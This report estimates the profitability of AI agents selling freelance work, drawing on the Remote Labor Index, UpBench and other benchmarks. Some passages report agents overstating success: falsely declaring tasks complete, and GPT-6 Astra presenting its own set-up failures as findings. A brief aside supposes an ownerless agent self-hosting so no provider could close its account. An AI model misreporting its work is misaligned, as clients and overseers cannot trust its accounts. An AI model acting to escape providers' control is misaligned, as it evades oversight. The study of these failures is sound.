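Agents can also pay to generate images, speech and video with other models. OpenAI's image models cost $30 per million output tokens in November 2026. If an image takes 4,000 tokens, 20 drafts cost $2.40. Live transcription cost $0.017 a minute, or about $1 for an hour of audio. Video could be much more expensive. At an assumed $0.20 per second of footage, each version of a one-minute advertisement would cost $12, and an agent might need several. For simple animation, the agent can write code that draws the frames and pay only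 for tokens and rendering time.

Web searches add little by comparison. Both Anthropic and OpenAI charged one cent per search, plus the cost of reading the results.

For writing or data work, these extras might cost less than a dollar. For 3D, video or architecture, they could easily exceed the token bill, particularly if the agent uses a cheap model. Published benchmark costs don't reflect this difference. Srinivasan and Menzies, for example, count only token payments and leave out hosting, outside tools and human review.

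### Buying tokens or running the model

An agent can also rent GPUs and run an open-weight model itself, but a single agent would rarely save money this way. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the predecessor of the model in the earlier table, has 284 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model). At one byte each, they take up 284 GB, so the model needs at least four 80 GB GPUs. Assuming each GPU rents for $2 an hour, the server costs $8 an hour. If the 200-step job takes two hours, it costs $16, almost as much as on Fable 5.2.

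Doubleword, a company that hosts open-weight models, charges $0.09 per million input tokens for V4 Flash, $0.02 for cache reads and $0.18 for output. Its price list is undated but covers the version DeepSeek released on 31 July 2026. At those prices the job costs 92 cents. A host can charge so little because its GPUs process many customers' requests together. GPUs that serve only one agent sit idle between jobs and while the agent waits for a tool to finish. If jobs fill only half the day, the cost of self-hosting doubles to $32 per attempt.

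To match Doubleword's price, the server would have to run 17 or 18 such jobs at once, day and night. It would also need memory for their records, some of which are hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and the model leaves only 36 GB of GPU memory free. A firm with a steady supply of work might manage this with more hardware, but an agent that wins a few contracts a week would not have enough jobs.

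Cache-read prices can make a large difference to the cost of a job, even between companies that host the same model. For V4 Pro, DeepSeek's larger model, Doubleword charges $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output, the same as DeepSeek's own peak rates in September 2026. But Doubleword charges $0.13 for cache reads, while DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed $0.044 at peak hours shortly before V4.1 Flash came out on 10 September. At these rates, the 200-step job would cost $6.59 from Doubleword and $2.86 from DeepSeek.

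An agent without an owner might pay extra to run its own model so that no model provider could close its account. But it would still depend on whoever rents it GPUs.

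## How often is the work accepted, and what does each accepted job then cost?

If each attempt costs $17 in inference and clients accept one job in six, each accepted job costs about $100 in inference. The best public evidence on acceptance is the Remote Labor Index, where the top score rose from 2.5% of projects in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. A 41.3% acceptance rate is enough to turn the loss in the earlier worked example into a small profit, provided that attempts cost about $50 and contracts are cheap to win.

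### Which projects are in the benchmark

Mazeika and colleagues started from Upwork's 64 job categories. They dropped categories that require physical labour, teamwork, contact with the client or access to the client's live systems. They also dropped work that takes time to evaluate, such as search engine optimisation, and work that evaluators could not view in a web browser, such as desktop software. They advertised on Upwork for freelancers in the remaining categories and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each.

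The freelancers supplied 550 projects. The team removed those with missing files or other problems, added a few dozen from outside Upwork, and ended up with 240 projects in 23 categories. The largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture and game development.

Two of these choices affect how well the score predicts an agent's acceptance rate. The team left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so an agent that sells articles might do better than its score suggests. But it also made sure that every brief was complete. Real job posts often leave things out, and an agent that guesses wrong about what the client wants may have its work rejected.

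### How the judges decide

Evaluators open both sets of files and give the agent's work one of three verdicts: not good enough for a reasonable client to accept, as good as the professional's, or better. Three people evaluate each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. At launch they took 11.4 minutes on average and could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. If the professional had left out something minor, the agent could leave it out too.

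Opening the files can reveal faults that a busy client would miss. The Center for AI Safety describes a project that asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that they can recognise good work, because almost every deliverable failed at launch. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything.

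The team's own checks are better evidence. The researchers re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had passed. They also checked one deliverable from each of 50 random projects for wrongful rejections and found none. With such a small sample, though, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still have been as high as 5.8%, more than twice the top score at launch. The launch scores could be too low by a few percentage points, which would be a large error for a score of 2.5% but a minor one for 41%.

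Most of the early failures were obvious. In about 400 evaluations, 45.6% of deliverables were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, with some having more than one of these problems. Failures included videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, which few clients would pay for even if they checked only briefly.

### Results from October 2025 to November 2026

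The newest scores come from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen that reproduces the top five from the leaderboard of 10 November 2026. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Anthropic also published the 41.3% figure when it launched Fable 5.2. Scale AI normally runs the human evaluations, so Anthropic probably didn't grade its own model.

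The table converts each score into a number of projects out of 240. Manus is a general-purpose commercial agent, and the Opus and Fable models are Anthropic's.

| Agent | Results published | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
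| Gemini 4 Argon | November 2026 | 17.1% | 41 |
| Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some reports from July, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. That score means 35 passes. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 passes out of 240, so Fable 5 seems to have passed three of those 22.

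The rise since launch reflects both better models and a more generous test set-up. At launch, agents had a budget of at most $30 per project, and one of the main scaffolds stopped after an hour by default. The July 2026 tests used the set-up described earlier, with more time, more money and a reviewing agent. Someone selling freelance work could use the same set-up, but would have to pay for it on every attempt.

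With only 240 projects, chance also affects the results. If the projects were a random sample of similar jobs, Fable 5.2's acceptance rate on such jobs could plausibly be between 35% and 48%, and Fable 5's between 12% and 21%. The gaps between GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are too small to show which is most reliable.

### The most an accepted project could have cost

The July spending caps, $50 per project for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5, give the most that each agent could have spent per accepted project:

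- GPT-5.5 could have spent at most $12,000 on 240 projects. It passed 15, which makes $800 each.
- Opus 4.8 had the same limit and passed 20, which makes $600 each.
- Fable 5 could have spent at most $36,000. It passed 38, which makes $947 each.

The mean project price is about $632, or $569 after a 10% platform fee. An agent that spent its whole budget on every attempt would therefore lose money with any of the three models, although Opus 4.8 would come close to breaking even. Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, but its budget was three times as large.

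These figures are based on spending caps rather than average spending. The Center for AI Safety chose the caps so that agents would not reach them on too many projects, so the real cost per accepted project was lower, perhaps much lower.

### Do agents succeed mainly on cheap projects?

Comparing costs with the mean price assumes that accepted projects are worth as much as the rest. The "dollars earned" figures that Mazeika and colleagues published at launch suggest they are worth less. Manus had six projects accepted, 2.5% of the total, but they were worth an average of $287, so it earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

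| Agent at launch | Projects passed | Dollars earned | Average per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | $287 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | $256 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | $172 |
| GPT-5, command line | 4 | $1,180 | $295 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | $173 |
| GPT-5, desktop | 2 | $858 | $429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | $105 |
| All seven | 27 | $6,626 | $245 |

The overall average of $245 is less than 40% of the mean price but above the median of $200. None of the seven passed any of the benchmark's very expensive projects, which pull the mean far above the median.

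This is weak evidence that cheaper projects are more likely to be accepted. If prices follow the log-normal distribution described earlier, six projects picked at random would average $287 or less about 30% of the time. The other agents add limited evidence because several of them may have passed the same projects. The average would also be too low if an accepted project had no recorded price, because that project would count as earning $0.

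Newer agents may also succeed on more valuable work. The Center for AI Safety found in July that success rates did not fall on projects that had taken people longer, and longer projects usually cost more. But its update did not include the agents' earnings, so the average value of Fable 5's 38 successes is unknown.

A seller can deal with this uncertainty by calculating break-even spending at both prices. The table below shows how much an agent could spend on inference per attempt without losing money. It keeps the earlier worked example's assumptions of a 10% fee, $10 of revisions and review per accepted job, and $5 to win each contract.

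| Agent | Accepted jobs average $632 | Accepted jobs average $245 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $30 | $8 |
| Opus 4.8 | $42 | $13 |
| Fable 5 | $84 | $28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $112 | $39 |
| Fable 5.2 | $226 | $82 |

The lower price reduces revenue by 61%, but break-even spending falls by more because the agent still has to pay for bids and revisions. For GPT-5.5, break-even spending falls by almost three-quarters. At $245 a job, GPT-5.5's $50 cap is about six times the average spending at which it would break even, and Fable 5's $150 cap is about five times its break-even average.

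### What agents actually spent

Mazeika and colleagues reported actual spending for the launch results. The average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, and every agent stopped before reaching $30. If that average applies to all seven set-ups in the table of dollars earned, their 1,680 attempts cost about $3,900 in total and yielded completed work worth $6,626.

Token costs therefore did not make those early agents unprofitable. At $5 per contract, winning 1,680 contracts would have cost another $8,400, more than twice the inference bill and more than the total value of the accepted work. When less than 2% of the work is accepted, almost any cost that an agent pays on every job leads to large losses.

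Average spending in the 2026 tests is harder to determine, but other benchmarks offer a rough guide. Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, covers more than 1,500 tasks in 55 kinds of desk work. According to BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*, Fable 5 passed 22% of the tasks at an average cost of $15.70, while GPT-5.5 passed 24% at $3.80. Both averages are about a tenth or less of the caps in the Remote Labor Index.

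If the two models spent the same amounts per attempt on freelance projects, inference would cost $61 per accepted project with GPT-5.5 and $99 with Fable 5. But GPT-5.5 would need to win more contracts for each accepted project. If the agent also paid $5 to win each contract, the total would be $141 with GPT-5.5 and $131 with Fable 5. At $17 per contract, the average worked out earlier for Freelancer.com, the totals would be $333 and $207.

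The $15.70 is probably too low for Remote Labor Index projects, which involve rendering, large files and repeated rounds of criticism. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that the newest model cost an average of $26.54 per task, and took 45 minutes, on general tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. Those tests aren't freelance work either, but they show that running a frontier model on a single task can cost more than the 200-step job priced earlier.

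Fable 5.2's inference cost per accepted project would be $64 at $26.54 per attempt, $121 at the $50 assumed in the worked example, and $364 if every attempt cost $150. That $364 is more than a typical $200 job pays, but less than the mean price of $632.

The worked example used an acceptance rate of 16%, close to Fable 5's score, and ended in a loss of $173.75 per accepted job. Replacing that rate with Fable 5.2's 41.25% and leaving everything else unchanged gives:

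M = 170 − 55 / 0.4125 = $36.67

The profit under these assumptions could easily disappear. It shrinks to about $8 if winning a contract costs $17, and becomes a loss of $60 if it costs $45, the rough estimate for an Upwork account without invitations. The calculation also assumes that paying clients accept work as often as the benchmark's evaluators do.

### Software work

Agents do much better on software tasks that a program can check. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave 17 models 21 tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites, and published the total cost for the leading models. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs for $75, or about $1.29 per success. Opus 5 also succeeded in 58 runs, for $120. Fable 5 succeeded in 57 runs for $146, or about $2.56 per success.

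At those costs, an agent with a 92% acceptance rate would keep nearly the whole fee on a $50 job after paying for tokens, and whether it made a profit would depend on the cost of winning the contract. But Fable 5.1's runs took a median of 5.4 minutes, and the model started with a defined task and a working project. A client who wants a small website may care about its appearance, change the brief or expect the freelancer to set up hosting.

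Before the Remote Labor Index, the best-known attempt to measure what models could earn also used freelance software work. *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) collected more than 1,400 Upwork tasks with total payouts of $1 million. In some tasks the model had to write code, from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In others it had to act as a manager and choose the best of several proposals from freelancers.

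The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.2% of the coding tasks in the public part of the benchmark. Including the management tasks, it earned $208,050 of a possible $500,800. That total is a poor estimate of freelance income, because much of it comes from choosing between solutions that people had written, and it leaves out the cost of computation. All the tasks came from one company, Expensify, so a model that works well with its code could have an advantage on many of them.

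*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (Noever and McKee, 2025) built a cheaper test from Freelancer.com job postings. It turned them into artificial programming and data tasks, gave each task an estimated price and checked the answers automatically. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, "earned" about $1.52 million, and GPT-4o mini $1.49 million.

These totals are much less informative than their size suggests, because no client ordered or paid for the work and the researchers could raise the totals just by generating more tasks. Automatic checks also require tasks with a definite right answer, which leaves out much of what makes freelance jobs hard. The benchmark is useful for ranking models on small programming problems, but its acceptance rates and prices don't belong in an estimate of M.

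### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives the results for six models. Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee would also have to meet. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

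Hong and colleagues say that the work on all of these tasks would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% here does not mean that the models finished 65% of the tasks. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment with such a low token limit that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In another, Fable 5.1 designed a chart too crowded to communicate its point.

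Mistakes like the first one are especially risky for a seller because they are harder to spot than a crowded chart. A client might not notice that a finding in a polished report comes from a faulty set-up. The agent could be paid at first and later face a refund request or a bad review, which a benchmark that stops at acceptance would not capture.

Epoch's results look worse than those of the Remote Labor Index, where evaluators accepted 17.9% of Fable 5.1's projects and 20.8% of GPT-6 Astra's. Part of the difference comes from Epoch's choice of tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The test therefore leaves out some of the work that an agent could most easily sell, as the Remote Labor Index does by excluding writing jobs.

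Epoch's staff also judge the work by their own standards and expect a model to pick up the institute's style from examples. A freelancer faces some of the same difficulty on a first job for a new client. In a later round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees. So even the model that passes 41% of freelance projects produces work at Epoch that a person has to correct. The value of such a draft to a seller depends on how long the corrections take and who pays for them.

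## When do retries, revisions, checks and choosing jobs pay?

An agent whose work clients accept only 16% of the time can still make a profit on $200 jobs if it recognises and turns down enough of the ones it would fail (about 60% in the earlier worked example). Retrying, paying a person for feedback and checking drafts can also raise the acceptance rate, but the agent pays for these on every job it takes, and a $200 job often brings in too little to cover them.

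### Retrying before delivery

An agent can run a job several times and deliver only the best result. This helps if the agent has a 16% chance of success at every job. If attempts are independent, all five attempts at a job fail with probability 0.84⁵, or 42%, so five attempts solve 58% of jobs. Retries don't help if the agent always succeeds at 16% of jobs and never at the rest, because five attempts still solve only 16%.

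The table below shows how this difference affects the margin on a $200 job. It assumes that an attempt costs $17, winning a contract costs $17, and an accepted job leaves $170 after the platform fee and revisions. It also assumes that the agent can tell for free when it has succeeded, and then stops.

| | One attempt | Up to five attempts, same chance on every job | Up to five attempts, 16% of jobs always solved |
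|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs solved | 16% | 58% | 16% |
| Average attempts per job | 1 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Net margin per accepted job | −$42.50 | $34.53 | −$399.50 |

Even when every job has the same chance of acceptance, retries leave the inference cost per accepted job at $17/0.16, or about $106. The agent saves money because it needs to win fewer contracts for each one that pays.

A retry is worth making if it costs less than $170 multiplied by its chance of success. At a 16% chance, the limit is $27.20, so a retry is worth making at $17 but not at $50.

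The agent also has to identify the good draft. If it makes five drafts and delivers one at random, clients still accept 16% of its work, even though it has paid for all five.

### Second attempts on real Upwork jobs

The best evidence on second attempts at freelance work comes from Upwork's researchers. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three agents on 322 jobs that freelancers had completed and clients had paid for. They chose simple jobs with a fixed price and a single milestone. Upwork says 90% of them had budgets between $10 and $200, and estimates that simple jobs like these make up less than 6% of the value of work on its platform.

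For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria, such as a required column in a spreadsheet. A job counted as complete only if the agent met every criterion marked critical or important. When an agent failed, a freelancer explained what was wrong with its work on each criterion it missed, and the agent tried again.

| Agent | Complete on first attempt | Complete after one round of feedback | Success rate of second attempts |
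|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Some failed jobs never got a second attempt, so the rates after feedback are slightly too low.

The jobs that Claude failed must have been harder for it than the average job. If every job had the same chance of success, Claude's second attempts would have succeeded about 40% of the time even without feedback, but they succeeded only 23% of the time with it.

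The other two agents' results are harder to interpret because their second attempts succeeded about as often as their first. Either the feedback was useless and every job was equally hard, or the remaining jobs were harder and the feedback made up for it. Yi and colleagues can't tell which because they didn't run second attempts without feedback. They also fitted a curve to Claude's results over three attempts, and it levels off at 57% of jobs. That figure is only a rough guess because they fitted three parameters to only three points.

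Other evidence suggests that an agent's success depends more on the job than on luck. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) ran versions of a small model several times on the same simulated household tasks. Only a small subset of the tasks had both successes and failures in both of the versions compared. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that current models still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

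Freelance work therefore probably falls between the two cases in the first table, closer to the one where retries are useless. A second attempt may be worth $17, but each failure makes it more likely that the agent can't do the job at all. Failed attempts also tend to cost more than successful ones, so persisting costs more than an estimate based on the average.

### Paying a person for feedback

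According to VentureBeat, each round of feedback in Upwork's study took an expert about 20 minutes. That costs $7.33 at $22 an hour, the average rate for Remote Labor Index projects, and $15.78 at the $47 an hour implied by the review costs in GDPval. Skilled reviewers may charge less, since the freelancers in Upwork's study had earned roughly $10 an hour (a little over $1 million in about 96,000 hours).

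Yi and colleagues give a formula for when the more expensive of two methods pays. The value of a completed job must be more than

V* = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

where c₁ and s₁ are the cost and success rate of the cheaper method, and c₂ and s₂ those of the more expensive one. For GPT-5, a reviewer would have to read all 100 drafts from 100 jobs, because nobody knows in advance which ones are bad. The agent would then redo about 80 jobs and complete 15 more. The table shows the contract price at which this breaks even after a 10% platform fee.

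| Reviewer's hourly rate | Attempt costs $1 | Attempt costs $17 |
|---|---|---|
| $22 | $59 | $153 |
| $47 | $121 | $214 |

A $200 job can therefore pay for one round of feedback if the reviewer or the attempts are cheap, but not if both are expensive. Many jobs in Upwork's study paid too little to cover a round of feedback. On $50 jobs, the 15 extra completions would bring in $687 after fees, while the reviews alone would cost $733 at $22 an hour.

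Andrew Rabinovich, Upwork's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that a person working with an agent needs "orders of magnitude" less time than one working alone. That may be true of jobs that take days, but a seller may still be unable to afford the human reviewer. Upwork also has a commercial interest in pairing agents with human experts, because it sells access to the experts.

Sellers can spend more on human help when more of their agents' work is accepted. At Fable 5.2's 41% acceptance rate, with $50 attempts and $5 to win each contract, a seller of $200 jobs could spend about $19 per deliverable on people before making a loss. That would pay for 52 minutes of work at $22 an hour or 24 minutes at $47. For comparison, the Remote Labor Index's three evaluators together spend about 34 minutes on each deliverable. At Fable 5's acceptance rate of about 16%, with the same costs, the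 seller would lose money even without paying for human help.

Clients who ask for changes provide feedback for free. If their comments helped as much as an expert's did for GPT-5, a second attempt would have a 19% chance of earning $180, so it would be worth spending up to $34 on it. But clients' comments are usually less thorough than a list of failed criteria, and some clients will ask for a refund instead.

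### Refunds and bad reviews

Neither UpBench nor the Remote Labor Index measures refunds or ratings, so any estimate of the cost of disappointing clients depends on assumptions. In the worked example, Fable 5.2 makes a profit of $36.67 per accepted job. If 10% of the clients who accepted the work later got a full refund, the profit would fall to about $22, and at 22% it would fall to zero.

The formula can also account for bad reviews. If p is the acceptance rate, the agent has (1 − p)/p rejected jobs for every accepted one. That is 5.25 rejections per accepted job at a 16% acceptance rate and 1.4 at 41%. If each rejection reduces future earnings by d, the margin per accepted job falls by d(1 − p)/p. Fable 5.2's profit would disappear if each rejection reduced future earnings by about $26.

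A loss of that size is plausible. Upwork's freelancers have a public Job Success Score, and the experts in its study all had 100%. An account whose clients reject more than half of its work would have to compete with freelancers like these. If it stopped getting invitations and had to rely on paid proposals, w could rise from $5 to $45, which would add $97 to the cost of each accepted job.

UpBench's completion rates are a poor predictor of client satisfaction because its criteria exclude taste and polish. Upwork warns that the rates don't show whether a client would pay.

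### Can an agent check its own work?

If an agent could spot its own failures, it could retry only when needed and cancel a job instead of delivering bad work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents working on the Remote Labor Index tend to overrate their work, so it added the reviewing agent described earlier. The reviewer opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief before sending it back for changes.

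The Center reports that this loop improves results, but it has not published scores with and without it, so a seller can't calculate how much the critic adds per dollar. If the loop increased the cost of an attempt from $17 to $50, it would have to raise the acceptance rate by at least 19 percentage points (33/170) to pay for itself on a $200 job.

A related experiment shows how unreliable such a critic might be. The Center built an automated judge, an agent that opens the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers set its pass threshold so that it passed about 3% of the work of four older agents, as human evaluators had. They then tried it on two newer models.

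| Model | Passed by the judge | Passed by people | Largest possible share of the judge's passes that people also passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.9% | 6.25% | 35% |
| Opus 4.8 | 18.8% | 8.33% | 44% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Of GPT-5.5's deliverables for 240 projects, the judge passed 43 and people passed 15. If all 15 were among the 43, about 35% (15/43) of what the judge passed was acceptable. The share is lower if the judge failed any of the 15.

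The Center says this is because checking this kind of work requires the same skills as doing it. A judge that can't use 3D software properly would miss faults like those in GPT-5.5's bathroom model. The judge did rank the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could still help a seller choose one.

If GPT-5.5 delivered only what the judge passed, clients would see at most 43 deliverables instead of 240, and the number of bad ones would fall from 225 to as few as 28. That would protect the account's reviews, but it would not reduce the inference bill for the 240 attempts. The agent would also have to cancel 197 contracts that it had already paid to win.

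Retrying until the judge approves could make the delivered work worse. Suppose that GPT-5.5 can do 15 of the 240 jobs every time and the others never, and that the judge wrongly passes 28 of every 225 bad drafts, independently each time. With up to five attempts per job, the judge would pass bad work on about 109 of the other 225 jobs. About 12% of the deliverables would be acceptable, compared with 35% after one attempt. A real seller would also not have the professional's version to compare against, which probably makes the check harder.

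In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and had each model review patches from the same model. In ordinary reviews, GPT-5.2 Codex predicted an average success rate of 73%, when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. Asking the reviewing model to look for faults helps somewhat.

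The ordinary reviews gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct. When the prompt told the reviewer to find bugs, that share fell to 45%. Each check cost $0.52 instead of $0.23, which is little compared with a $17 attempt. But for GPT-5.2 Codex, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so it didn't help tell them apart.

An agent's statement that it has finished is even weaker evidence. *CURA* (2026) reports results for two agents on 361 computer tasks. The stronger agent solved 80.3% of the tasks and never reported failure. Its claims of success were correct 80.7% of the time, so they added almost no information. The weaker agent solved 31% and reported failure 142 times.

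*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared about 65% of the altered tasks complete, but had failed more than half of those. In one case, another model submitted a return request, got a false confirmation and declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

Simple checks by ordinary software may be better value. In UpBench, requirements about the format and content of deliverables made up 15% of the criteria that agents failed, and requirements about spreadsheet columns and rows made up another 9%. A short program can count words or check for missing columns at almost no cost. Such checks don't cover qualities like how good a logo looks, but they could prevent some rejections.

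### Choosing the right kind of job

Unlike the other methods, choosing jobs lets the agent avoid the cost of a failed attempt altogether. In the worked example, the agent loses $2,780 by taking all 100 jobs. If it took only the 16 it could do, it would earn $115 on each, or $1,840 in total, without being any more capable.

The agent doesn't have to choose jobs perfectly, because it breaks even when clients accept 32% of the jobs it takes. If it took all 16 good jobs, it could also take 33 of the 84 bad ones without losing money.

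The simplest way to choose is by category. The table shows how often two of the agents in UpBench completed jobs without feedback.

| Kind of work | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web, mobile and software development | 68% | 53% |
| Data science and analytics | 64% | 50% |
| Engineering and architecture | 56% | 30% |
| Writing | 51% | 14% |
| Sales and marketing | 32% | 7% |
| Accounting and consulting | 31% | 21% |
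| Admin support | 21% | 6% |
| Translation | 17% | 8% |

GPT-5 completed less than 20% of all jobs but passed the 32% threshold in software and data science. In the worked example, a seller who took only $200 software jobs would make about $66 on each accepted job if GPT-5's acceptance rate equalled its completion rate. Claude also passed the threshold in engineering and writing, so a seller needs results for the particular model rather than a general list of tasks AI does well.

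Some of these percentages come from very few jobs. The study has only 14 jobs in data science and 12 in translation. Its agents used models from 2025 and had no web access. Under the published procedure, they also received the grading criteria with each job, which a client would rarely provide.

In the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues found that early agents succeeded mostly at different work: audio and image projects, such as separating vocals from a song or creating a logo, and report writing, web scraping and interactive charts. They failed at many projects that required inspecting something visual and interactive, including games and architecture. Engineering and architecture was one of the agents' better categories in UpBench, probably because its jobs were chosen to be simpler, so sellers can't judge a job's difficulty well from its category alone.

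An agent could learn its own acceptance rates by taking jobs, but ten trial jobs in each of UpBench's eight categories would lose about $2,200, assuming the worked example's costs and a 16% average acceptance rate. Testing the agent on old jobs instead would avoid bad reviews, but the firm would still pay for inference and grading.

### Predicting success before starting

Within a category, the agent has to judge each job from its description. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this with programming contracts. A model earned $1 for a correct solution, lost $1 for an incorrect one, and could decline any contract. It could solve half of the tasks, so taking every contract would earn nothing on average, while taking only those it could solve would earn $0.50 per contract offered.

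Each trial offered the model nine contracts in a row and showed it the result of each one it accepted. All the models remained overconfident. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profit rose.

From the start, Sonnet had some ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. That ability did not improve, but Sonnet could benefit from it only after becoming more cautious. The models mostly made sensible decisions given their own estimates of success, so their losses came from estimates that were too high.

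Choosing real jobs would be harder than this. Barkan and colleagues used tasks that the original models had either all solved or all failed, which leaves out borderline cases. They also turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that no model could solve the task before deciding whether to accept it.

A seller can correct for an agent's steady overconfidence by taking only the jobs with the highest estimates. The outcome then depends on whether the agent ranks jobs correctly. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

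Kaddour and colleagues asked models to predict success before starting work. GPT-5.2 Codex scored 0.62, Opus 4.5 0.64 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.53. These scores were slightly higher than those for ordinary reviews of finished patches, though the differences could be due to chance. So an agent may learn little about its chances of success by paying for the attempt first.

A score of 0.62 isn't enough to make the worked example profitable. If the estimates for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, an agent with a 16% acceptance rate would raise it to about 28% by taking only its most promising 10% of jobs, which is still below the 32% it needs. With a score of 0.85, the same strategy would raise the rate to about 64% and produce a profit of $84 per accepted job.

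Training could improve these predictions. Hathidara rewarded a small model for stating, at each step, a probability of success that matched the task's eventual outcome. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, the model's AUROC rose from close to 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Those scores include late steps, when success is easier to predict, and in two of the environments a formula using only the step number and output length did at least as well.

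In live runs, the trained model could predict some of its failures at the first step of a task, which is what a seller needs for choosing jobs. It was much worse at distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task, so the training would help less with retries. It is unknown whether the method works on freelance projects or with a frontier model.

Stopping a job early is the next best option after declining it, but agents are poor at this too. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' confidence usually fell during a task, and by almost the same amount whether the attempt succeeded or failed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on analytical tasks in which they had to decide at certain points whether to proceed. The agents went ahead in 92% of the cases where they should have, but stopped in only 19% of the cases where they should have stopped.

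A reliable agent has less to gain from being selective. Suppose Fable 5.2, with its 41% acceptance rate, ranked jobs with a score of 0.62 and declined the less promising half. Its profit per accepted job would rise from about $37 to $59, but its total profit from 100 offers would fall slightly, from $1,510 to $1,460, because it would complete fewer jobs. The declined jobs would have more than a 32% chance of success, which makes them worth taking unless better ones are available. Other agents are also likely to bid on the easiest jobs, which could lower what those jobs pay.

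## Do longer jobs leave a larger margin or a smaller one?

On software tasks, agents fail more often as the work gets longer, so the seller's profit per accepted job rises with length at first but eventually turns into a loss. On the mixed freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, agents do about as well on long projects as on short ones, and a reliable enough agent would earn more from the long ones.

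### The half-life model

The simplest model of how success falls with length comes from Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a job, where minutes are the time a person would need. The chance of success is then

p = 0.5^(t / h)

where t is the job's length in human hours and h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a five-hour half-life succeeds at 87% of one-hour jobs, 50% of five-hour jobs and 25% of ten-hour jobs. One would expect this pattern if a job were a chain of steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole job.

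The number of attempts per success, 1/p, doubles each time a job gets one half-life longer, while the job's price grows only in proportion to its hours. For long enough jobs, a success must therefore cost more than the price.

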